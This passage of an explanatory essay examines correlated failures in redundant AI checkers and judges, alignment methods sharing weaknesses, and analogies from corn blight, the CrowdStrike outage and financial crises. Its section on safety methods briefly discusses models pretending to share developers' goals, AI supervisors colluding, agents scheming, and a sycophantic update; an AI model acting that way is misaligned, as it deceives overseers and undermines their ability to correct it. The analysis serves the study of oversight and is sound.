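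Most of the faults concerned two conditions about whether three points would fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle with a radius of 5 is big enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program that used the circle through all three would wrongly calculate that the points don't fit inside a circle with a radius of 6.

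Other failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Two ways of measuring it are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers with the rounded comparisons the specification requires.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis suggests that the circle fault was a mistake in geometry. A checker that knows the geometry can catch that fault. If a clause in the specification has two reasonable meanings, however, even a very capable checker may choose the wrong one, so somebody has to ask whoever wrote the specification.

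Ron and colleagues next tried majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. So voting helped, even though the programs didn't fail independently.

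Voting still helped far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. With the same individual failure rates, groups would then have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131. The worst program also accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which falls from 387 to about 173 without it. Voting was therefore very good at overruling one unusually bad program but much less effective against the fault that many programs shared.

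The experiment used one specification and one program per combination, so another problem could give quite different numbers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a broader study by Nogueira and colleagues, with 224 problems and 12 models. In that study, majority voting among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Both studies are preprints and have not yet been peer reviewed.

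### Judges and the models they resemble

Checking an answer is a different job from writing one, and it can be easier. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied whether AI judges are fair to models that make different mistakes from their own. The researchers first needed a measure of similarity that didn't rate two models as alike just because both were usually right.

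Their measure is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Suppose two models answer multiple-choice questions with *k* options each. On each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the results. The average of these sums over all the questions is the observed agreement, *A*. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, the agreement expected by chance is

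*C* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models choose the right answer, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong one. Then

CAPA = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, *C* is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.42.

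Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. Part of this is fair, because more accurate models deserve higher marks. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

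In one example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. Kim and colleagues had also found that judges overrate models from their own company. The judges in Goel and colleagues' study favoured similar models from other companies too, so an institution can't avoid the bias just by choosing a judge from a different supplier.

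Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had differed more before training, presumably because the smaller model had learned things the larger one hadn't.

The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, which means their mistakes were more alike. If that continues, AI checkers may become less independent just as institutions come to rely on them for work that people can no longer check.

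CAPA's chance level treats every question as equally hard, the kind of simple baseline that Jo and colleagues criticised. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty didn't explain the trend. But their study shows correlations. To prove that similarity causes the bias, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

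### Panels of judges

The newest evidence covers much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench test. The three judges were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of judgements, that correlation makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, while three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached about 98%.

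On 300 pairs from another test about the safety of answers, the same three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. An institution would have done better on these pairs by picking one judge at random than by letting all three vote.

Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the six leading judges they tested were correlated because some pairs were hard to judge. On RewardBench, the correlation hardly changed when they adjusted for how hard each pair was for five smaller models. That makes shared difficulty a less likely explanation, though the pairs that are hard for smaller models may differ from those that are hard for the leading judges.

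*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the main test, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99% of the time.

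Kohli defined the right answer as the one that most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Agreement among the judges is still useful information. They were right on only about 63% of the items on which they split, so a unanimous answer was much more reliable than a divided one, though not nearly as reliable as it looked.

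Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises institutions to treat unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign, because a shared failure can look just like well-founded agreement.

Adding judges or combining their votes in better ways may not help much. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the votes, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the right answers. On one of the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time and the panel only 77.7%. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling products outperformed every individual judge, although it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. An institution also can't tell which judge is best unless it has some cases with trusted answers.

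### Safety methods with the same weak points

Developers also combine several methods of giving a model the right objective, hoping that one will work where another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only to the extent that the methods fail under different conditions.

Dung and Mai considered seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are fairly cheap and fit easily into current training. In the first, people rate the model's answers. In the second, another AI model rates them, following written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if

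- AI abilities advance too far or too suddenly;
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals;
- narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one; or
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The two methods that use AI supervisors could also fail if the models colluded. A developer who used all three might therefore have much less protection than the number of methods suggests.

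Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may discover that one is being deceptive. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal patterns linked to a trait such as honesty and change them directly. Dung and Mai think that each method would cover most of the other's weaknesses, though either could fail if good behaviour didn't carry over to new situations. They classify only one of the seven methods, "Scientist AI", as safe from that problem. It is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

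The two researchers call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on measurements. In their table, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses of one method, iterated amplification, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting shared weaknesses also can't show how likely the methods are to fail together, because some of the conditions may be much more likely than others. The analysis is more useful as a guide to what to test. A method that is mediocre on its own could be worth developing if it worked where the usual ones fail.

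### Ten papers, one assumption

Some developers hope to use AI agents to do safety research. Each generation of agents would help show that the next is safe, then hand the research over to it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

They imagine agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). All ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong, even though ten papers look like strong evidence.

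Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that reviewers start out thinking that the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would have come out favourably anyway. The chance of scheming is then

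(0.2 + 0.8/1,024) / (1 + 0.2 + 0.8/1,024) ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Even a thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 17%. The shared theory sets a floor, just as a common cause does when several checkers look for the same error.

Human researchers share theories and habits too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI agents because they may share weights and training data, and because agents that learned from the same reward model inherit its biases. Agents can also produce far more papers than anybody can read carefully. If people reward agents for research that looks convincing, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

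In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but here an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but ran no experiment, so its size is unknown. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. They also propose testing whether agents can forecast related events correctly, which would show whether the agents can combine evidence that isn't independent.

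### Finding a checker that fails differently

Ghanem suggests measuring whether a checker is independent of the model whose work it reviews, instead of assuming that it must be because another company sells it. Let *b* be the chance that the model makes an error on a particular case, and *t* the chance that the checker would miss it. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

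The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the same kinds of case where the model tends to make them.

Suppose that a tenth of an insurer's claims concern water that came up through the drains. The model gets half of those wrong but only 1% of the others, or 5.9% overall. The checker would miss 90% of errors on drain claims but only 10% on the others, which averages 18% over all claims. Multiplying the averages suggests that errors get past both on about 1.1% of claims. The true figure is

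0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0459

or about 4.6%, more than four times as many.

The insurer could discover this by planting errors in randomly chosen claims. The checker would miss 18% of the planted errors but 78% of the model's own. Ghanem's measure is the second rate divided by the first, here about 4.3, and a ratio of one would mean independence. To calculate it, someone must first investigate some claims from scratch to find a sample of the model's own errors. The insurer would also have to repeat the test whenever it updated either model.

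A different model is the easiest alternative to try. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely available models, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A small model's disagreement may be better used as a reason to look again than as an equal vote.

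A checker with different information can catch other kinds of error, even if it runs the same model. If the insurer's model refuses a claim because it never saw the plumber's report, a copy that reads the report may reach the right decision. The report would not help if both copies misread the policy in the same way.

Ordinary software and mathematical proofs don't share an AI model's habits. A few tests with long, thin triangles could have exposed the circle fault in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Ghanem cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers have mathematically proved meets its specification. The proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and other software, and it covers only what the engineers wrote into the specification. For the insurers, a simple program could confirm that every refusal mentions the right of appeal, but it couldn't check whether the rest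 of the letter would discourage people from appealing.

A person may notice a flaw that AI checkers share, but people easily lose their independence when they work with AI. Ghanem describes an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. An insurer can protect its reviewers' independence by having them record their own decision before they see the model's. Ghanem cites evidence from Buçinca and colleagues that this kind of design reduces overreliance on AI.

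Even a fully independent checker can fail if it has the wrong instructions. If the insurers ask only whether their refusal letters are accurate and polite, another company's model, a fixed rule and a careful person could all correctly answer yes, even if the letters discourage people with good claims from appealing. Ghanem argues that only the people responsible for a system can decide what it ought to do. So someone at the insurers would have to decide that the letters must not discourage these people, and then have the checkers look for that.

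## What do crop epidemics and software outages show about uniformity?

Nobody has yet recorded many institutions failing together because their AI models pursued the same flawed objective, so people who worry about this often argue from other things that became uniform, usually crops and software. Both have failed on a large scale for reasons that investigators understand well, but neither closely matches the case of the insurers' discouraging letters.

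### Corn without tassels

In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop, at a cost of one billion dollars (Bruns, 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*). Most of the corn planted that year shared a weakness that came from a labour-saving method.

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. A seed company grows the lines in neighbouring rows and must keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. Corn pollen comes from the tassel at the top of the plant, so companies sent people through the fields to pull the tassels off those plants. Breeders then found plants that produced no working pollen because of something in their cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Seed inherits its cytoplasm from the plant that bears it, so a company could breed the trait into a line and stop pulling tassels.

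Several kinds of cytoplasm had this effect, but Shike writes in *When the Corn Died* that companies preferred the Texas, or T, type because it kept working in hot weather. Each company had a good reason to choose it, and none was responsible for how much of the country's corn ended up with it. A seed company scientist Shike interviewed put the share at about 80% of US seed. Sidik, in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*, puts it at up to 90% of the corn grown.

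The gene that stopped the pollen also made the plants susceptible to one strain of the blight fungus, according to the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*. Plant scientists later found that this strain, race T, makes a toxin that targets URF13, a protein in plants with T cytoplasm, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. The same protein makes the plants sterile, so even a more careful breeder couldn't have kept this useful trait and removed the weakness. Similarly, the insurers' model has a skill at wording refusals that both earns the reward and does the harm.

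In the spring of 1970, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that American corn hybrids came from many different inbred lines but had essentially one cytoplasm. Farmers could easily have thought their corn was more varied than it was. If a farmer bought three hybrids from three companies to spread his risk, all three probably had T cytoplasm. Three insurers that fine-tune the same model on their own records could likewise think their models are more different than they are.

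High overall variety can also be misleading, because it doesn't rule out a shared weakness. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but all were susceptible to a fungus that virtually destroyed them. The National Academies therefore distinguish uniformity from vulnerability. Plants are vulnerable only if they share a weakness to something that can reach them. The Academies consider cases like the chestnut unusual.

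### Bad luck or a blunder?

There were warnings before 1970. Bruns reports that researchers discovered the new strain in the Philippines in 1961. In the summer of 1968, a strange rot appeared on ears of corn at a few isolated seed farms in Illinois and Iowa. *Altered Harvest* (Doyle, 1985) reports that scientists took it for a combination of two familiar diseases. Hooker noticed the blight's symptoms in the autumn of 1969, but by then the next year's seed was already in storage. A few months later he wrote that "a majority of America's most valuable crop is now uniformly susceptible". The spring that followed was unusually warm and wet, which suited the fungus.

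In 1972 the National Academy of Sciences published a report on the epidemic, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*. It blamed "a quirk in the technology" of producing seed and warned that other crops were uniform too. In 1969, six inbred lines went into the hybrids grown on at least 71% of the country's corn land, and two varieties covered 96% of its pea land. Textbooks have since often presented the epidemic as the fault of breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity.

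In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) regard the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky result of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient. This is a fair defence of the individual companies, since the strain that did the damage first appeared in the Corn Belt only in 1969, but a weaker defence of the industry. Nobody could have predicted that particular strain, but breeders could have seen that planting most of a country's corn with one cytoplasm would make any disease that attacked the cytoplasm a national problem.

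The losses were also smaller than the share of corn at risk. If 80% of the crop had T cytoplasm and nearly all of the 15% loss fell on it, the blight destroyed about a fifth of the vulnerable corn. Damage was worst in river bottoms and in fields with poor drainage or little air movement, where some farmers harvested only 10 to 15 bushels an acre. Local conditions thus determined how much of the vulnerable corn was lost. Conditions may similarly affect which copies of a flawed AI model fail, as they did with the agents in OpenAI's tests.

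### Half a crop of safe seed

The recovery was quick. According to Pataky's summary of a talk on the epidemic, researchers had identified the blight's cause and a likely solution by late summer 1970, while it was still spreading. They would go back to ordinary cytoplasm and pull the tassels off by hand. For 1971 the industry had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half a crop, and some farmers had to plant seed saved from earlier hybrid harvests. Companies grew extra seed over the winter and sold new hybrids without their usual long testing. The epidemic lasted only one year, even though much of the 1971 crop was presumably still vulnerable, so the weather may have helped. In 1972 the average corn yield was 10% above the previous record.

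All this was possible because breeders still had lines with ordinary cytoplasm and seed companies still knew how to remove tassels. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the replacement hybrids didn't perform as well as the ones with T cytoplasm, which is presumably why so few had been in use. An insurer that kept some staff who could write refusal letters would similarly be paying for an inferior method in most years so that it had a fallback when it needed one.

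The weakness remained in some places even after people knew about it. South African breeders withdrew T cytoplasm only after an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*. The National Academies report that farmers in India kept planting a wheat called Sonalika over vast areas after experts stopped recommending it because it was susceptible to leaf rust. The farmers had reasons to keep it, since it ripened early and its grain was a good colour. Institutions could have equally sensible reasons for keeping an AI model after someone shows that it has a flaw.

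It is also unclear whether American crops became less uniform afterwards. Duvick, a plant breeder, examined seed industry figures in 1981 and argued that diversity had increased since 1969. Smith objected that many of the new varieties had the same ancestors. The US Department of Agriculture had by then stopped recording how much land each variety covered, so nobody could repeat the 1969 count. Counting AI suppliers has the same weakness Smith saw in counting varieties, because different suppliers' models may come from the same base model.

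The comparison with corn probably exaggerates the danger of a shared AI model in one important way. Growing one variety widely makes a matching disease more likely to appear, because a new strain of fungus that can attack the most common plant finds food everywhere and multiplies. But a storm is no more likely when 1,000 insurers use the same model to assess the damage. Wide use does give people more reason to look for ways to trick the model, since a trick that works on 1,000 insurers is worth more than one that works on a single insurer.

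In another way, the comparison understates the danger, because blight left marks on the leaves that any farmer could see. One man in Indiana planted 15 acres of a new hybrid that didn't yet have T cytoplasm, and it stood out so clearly that other farmers drove over to ask what he had done. By contrast, anyone who compared insurers by their appeals would mistake the ones with the flaw for the healthy ones.

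### Sticky rice between the rows

The best-known test of mixed planting took place in Yunnan, in south-west China, where Youyong Zhu and colleagues worked with farmers on thousands of fields. They reported the results in 2000 in *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice*. Sticky rice sells well in Yunnan but is very susceptible to rice blast, another fungal disease. In five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, farmers planted rows of sticky rice between groups of rows of a more resistant hybrid, and the researchers kept some single-variety plots for comparison. In the mixed fields, the sticky rice had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more than when grown alone. By the end of the second year, the farmers had stopped spraying against the disease.

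Some of this benefit probably came from the height of the plants rather than their genes. The sticky rice was taller than the hybrid, so in a mixed field its ears stood in drier and better-ventilated air, which is less favorable to the fungus. Still, mixtures have also slowed diseases in other crops. The National Academies cite reports that mixtures yield at least as much as their varieties grown separately, and that their yields usually vary less with the conditions. They also note that mills and other processors may not want a mixture, especially of wheat.

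A small calculation shows why mixing can protect plants that are still susceptible. Suppose that a diseased plant infects *R* others when all its neighbours are susceptible. If only a share *s* of the neighbours are susceptible and spores land at random, it infects

*R* × *s*

others on average. The disease spreads if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. With *R* at 4 and a field of only sticky rice, one diseased plant leads to 4⁵, or 1,024, new cases in the fifth round of infection. If one plant in five is sticky rice, each diseased plant infects only 0.8 others, and the fifth round has about a third of a case. Susceptible plants have become five times rarer, but their disease has fallen by far more than that.

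The sticky rice in Yunnan was much healthier when grown among other varieties, but this extra benefit doesn't carry over to the insurers' letters, because the flaw doesn't pass from one insurer to another. If 800 of the 1,000 insurers switched to sound models, each of the other 200 would still leave 80 more people a year without their money.

Mixing models could do better against a trigger that spreads, such as a sentence that makes one model approve bad claims. When most insurers use other models, most people who try the sentence will find that it doesn't work and have no reason to pass it on. It could then die out, as a disease does in a mixed field.

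### From fields to Windows

In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other computer security specialists applied the farming comparison to Microsoft in a paper called *CyberInsecurity*. Nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, so a hostile program that exploited one flaw in Windows could spread to a large part of the world's computers. One such program, Blaster, had done a good deal of damage the month before. Customers had good reasons to choose Windows, especially that it ran the programs and opened the files everyone else used. Geer and colleagues argued that this uniformity was dangerous anyway and that governments should act, for example by limiting any one operating system to half of the computers in government or in any critical industry. The trade association that published the paper had several of Microsoft's competitors among its members, which hurt the paper's reception.

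Critics objected that diversity is expensive. An organisation with two operating systems needs staff who can maintain both, is more likely to set one up badly, and gives intruders more flaws to look for. Suppose that in any month each operating system has a 10% chance of having a flaw that an intruder can use, independently of the other. A firm with one system has a 10% chance of a break-in, which could reach all its machines. If the firm divides its machines between two systems, the chance of a break-in somewhere rises to 19%, but the chance that all its machines are exposed falls to 1%. Dividing them would suit a hospital that can manage with half its computers, but not a firm that keeps the same secrets on both systems, because one break-in is enough to lose them.

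Attackers can also prepare for more than one system. Corn with ordinary cytoplasm was safe from race T's toxin, but a criminal group can write one attack for Windows and another for its rival. Diversity then makes attacks take more work but doesn't prevent them. Many programs also run on several operating systems and have the same flaws on each. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to record their activity, exposed both Windows and Linux machines, so a rule about operating systems would have made little difference.

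Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in 2009 that a monoculture could be a sensible defence if it came with automated diversity. For example, an operating system can put programs at different places in memory on each computer, so an attack that depends on knowing the place will usually fail. This is much cheaper than maintaining several systems, because users don't notice the difference. But it wouldn't help with a flawed objective, because the rearranged program still does exactly what it did before, including anything its developers specified badly.

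So the objections about attackers matter most for AI models that people are trying to trick, and hardly at all for the insurers' letters, which involve no attacker. The objection about shared components matters for both, because two companies' models may look as different as Windows and Linux and still have learned from similar data or rewards.

### Seventy-eight minutes

The outage of July 2024 also happened without an attacker. Many large organisations protect their computers with Falcon, a program from the security company CrowdStrike. Several times a day, the company sends Falcon new files that describe the latest signs of an attack. In February 2024 it introduced a new type of description with 21 fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the code meant to fill them provided only 20 values.

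The mismatch did no harm for months because Falcon never tried to read the missing value. A set of 12 automated test cases was written to accept anything in the last field, and so were the first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers in the spring. CrowdStrike also had a program that checked every new file before release, but it made the same mistaken assumption that all 21 values would be available, so it missed the error. As with Ariane 5's guidance software, the months without failure showed only that nothing had yet triggered the fault.

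On 19 July, a new file required Falcon to read the 21st value for the first time, but that value didn't exist. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where trying to read a missing value stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 Universal Time and corrected it at 05:27. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), machines that downloaded it during those 78 minutes could crash. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and were unaffected.

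Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was far out of proportion to that share because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and emergency telephone lines stopped working. At a hearing recorded in the US House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a congressman cited an insurer's estimate that the outage affected a quarter of the 500 largest US companies and caused losses of $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike had 17.7% of the market for this kind of security product.

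Geer and colleagues could claim some support from this, since organisations that also had Linux or Apple machines could keep using those. Their critics could too, since the fault was in a program that ran on top of Windows, and more than 99% of Windows machines escaped it. Looking only at operating systems would have shown a monoculture but not which machines were in danger. For AI, this suggests counting the institutions in each critical service that depend on a particular model, as well as the model's share of all users, because a model with 1% of users could still be the one that most hospitals rely on.

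Correcting the file protected machines that hadn't yet downloaded the faulty version, but it didn't repair those that had. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, to catch hostile programs that do the same, so many affected machines crashed again before they could fetch the corrected file. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* lists steps for repairing a virtual server, including detaching its disk, attaching it to another server and deleting the faulty file. Staff had to repair computers one by one unless their organisation could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty release, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

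A developer can replace an AI model on its own servers much more easily, but the replacement affects only future outputs. If the insurers' developer withdrew its model, the people the letters had already discouraged would still not have their money. Someone would have to find them one by one, and some of them would have missed the appeal deadline.

The biggest difference between the CrowdStrike outage and a flawed objective is that the outage was obvious, because the computers crashed. CrowdStrike found and corrected the error in a little over an hour. If the file had instead made Falcon ignore one kind of attack, the computers would have kept running and the company might have taken months to find out.

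### Releasing in stages

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release new files in stages instead of to everyone at once. It now sends each file to a small group of machines, waits while it collects data from them, and then moves on to a larger group or withdraws the file. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited for an hour, the crash would have hit about 85,000 of them. Another security company, Symantec, had begun releasing updates gradually after a faulty one crashed its customers' computers in 2007. At the hearing, the same congressman said he wanted to know whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when it designed its own process.

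How well this works depends on the fault. Suppose that the first group has *n* members. Each has a chance *p* of meeting the trigger before the release widens, and if it fails, there is a chance *v* that somebody recognises the failure. If the members' chances are independent,

*P*(the first group reveals the fault) = 1 − (1 − *pv*)ⁿ

*p* and *v* were both high for the July file, so a first group of a few dozen machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault. If *p* is one in 100,000, a first group of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, even if everybody recognises the failure when it happens.

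A larger group is more likely to reveal a fault with a rare trigger only if the trigger reaches members separately. If the trigger is a storm or a court ruling that reaches everyone or no one, 1,000 insurers are hardly more likely to reveal the fault than ten in the same place. Only waiting longer would help, and that could take many years. Farmers adopted T cytoplasm gradually over many years, and no stage revealed its weakness because race T wasn't in the Corn Belt yet. A gradual release of CrowdStrike's new type of description in the spring wouldn't have revealed the missing value either, because the early files worked on every machine that received them.

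Gradual release also leaves the last machines to update unprotected for longer, because Falcon's files describe attacks that criminals are already using. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reports that customers can now choose whether to be among the first to receive these files or to wait. Most would presumably rather let others find the faults. If every customer waited for the same period, they would all install the file together, before any other customer had tested it.

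If the objective is flawed, *v* may be close to zero however large the first group is. CrowdStrike watches for crashes, false alarms and slow computers, which are hard to mistake for success. But the fall in appeals at the first ten insurers would seem like a reason to speed up the release, much as users' approval encouraged OpenAI to launch its sycophantic update.

The developer could raise *v* by measuring whether people with good claims got their money. This takes longer than counting crashes, because a claimant may have months to appeal and the insurer may need several more to decide. If the outcome took a year to learn and the developer replaced its model every six months, the first ten insurers would have switched to a newer version before anyone knew whether the old one had been fit to release.

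## What do financial crises show about institutions that act alike?

Two investment funds that have never dealt with each other may own the same shares. If one has to sell quickly, the price falls and the other loses money, even if nothing is wrong with its own staff or software. Crops and computers have no close equivalent of this. One institution's reaction to trouble can harm others by moving prices, and the damage is greatest when they all react in the same way.

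### Three days in August 2007

On Tuesday 7 August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer model began losing money much faster than their managers had thought possible. The funds had bought shares that their models favoured and "shorted" shares that their models disliked, which means they borrowed those shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. This was meant to protect them if the whole market fell, because they would lose on the shares they owned but gain on those they had shorted. The market rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, but the funds still lost heavily.

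Funds keep their holdings secret, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that probably had something in common with the funds' own. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before, relative to the average, and shorted those that had done best. It lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. A fund that ran it with $8 of positions for every dollar of its own would have lost about a quarter of its money in those first three days.

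Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on American mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had shorted. Some of them then had to close positions too. The rebound on Friday fits this explanation, because shares that fall only because of forced selling tend to recover once the selling stops. But Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices and had no record of who had sold.

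Borrowing can force a fund to sell shares when their price falls. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own, borrows $80 million, and buys $100 million of shares. Its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, the fund loses $1 million, and its remaining $19 million is enough to hold only $95 million of shares. It has $99 million, so it must sell $4 million.

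Now suppose that selling $8 million of these shares lowers their price by another 0.1%. If only one fund holds them, its sale lowers the price by 0.05% and the trouble soon fades. If ten such funds hold them, they sell $40 million between them and the price falls by another 0.5%. That forces them to sell half as much again, and the total fall is

1% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2%

With 20 funds, each round of selling lowers the price by as much as the round before, so the fall continues until somebody else finds the shares cheap enough to buy. Every fund in this example has the same rules and the same amount of debt. Only the number of funds has changed, and a manager can't see that number in his own accounts.

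The strategy's success had probably made the problem worse. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, its average daily profit fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, presumably in part because more people were using similar strategies. Funds had to borrow more to maintain their returns, so they became more fragile as their number grew.

Something similar may have happened on 19 October 1987, when the main index of US shares fell by almost 23% in a day. Investors with about $60–90 billion of shares were using "portfolio insurance", rules for selling as prices fell to keep losses below a chosen limit. This could work for one pension fund, because others would be there to buy. When many funds followed the rules at once, their sales pushed prices down further, and the rules then required them to sell more. The size of this effect is still disputed, since markets also fell sharply in countries where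 hardly anybody used portfolio insurance.

### What is safest for each bank

These funds could at least have borrowed less. The problem is harder when the choice that makes each institution safer also makes it more like the others. *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) analyses this problem in banks. A bank lowers its own chance of failing by spreading its money over many kinds of asset. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same portfolio, and losses that ruin one bank will ruin the others too.

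Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, for houses and for ships. In any year, each kind has a 9% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 25% of its money.

If one bank makes only house loans and the other only ship loans, each fails with a probability of 10%, and both fail with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If each bank instead divides its money equally, it can survive a 40% loss on one kind of loan, because that costs it only 20% of its money. It now fails only if at least one kind loses 80%, or if both lose 40%:

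(1 − 0.99²) + 0.09² = 0.0199 + 0.0081 = 0.028

Each bank has cut its risk of failure from 10% to 2.8%. But the banks now have identical portfolios, so they always fail together, and the chance of losing both has risen from 1% to 2.8%.

The better arrangement depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than to lose one. With separate portfolios, exactly one bank fails in 18% of years. Identical portfolios are still the better choice if a double failure does two or even five times as much harm as a single one, and become the worse choice only if it does more than ten times as much. Beale and colleagues also let the cost to society grow faster than the number of failed banks, and found that regulators might then prefer banks to diversify in different ways from one another. A bank has little reason to do this on its own, since it benefits from its own safety and other people bear much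 of the cost when banks fail together.

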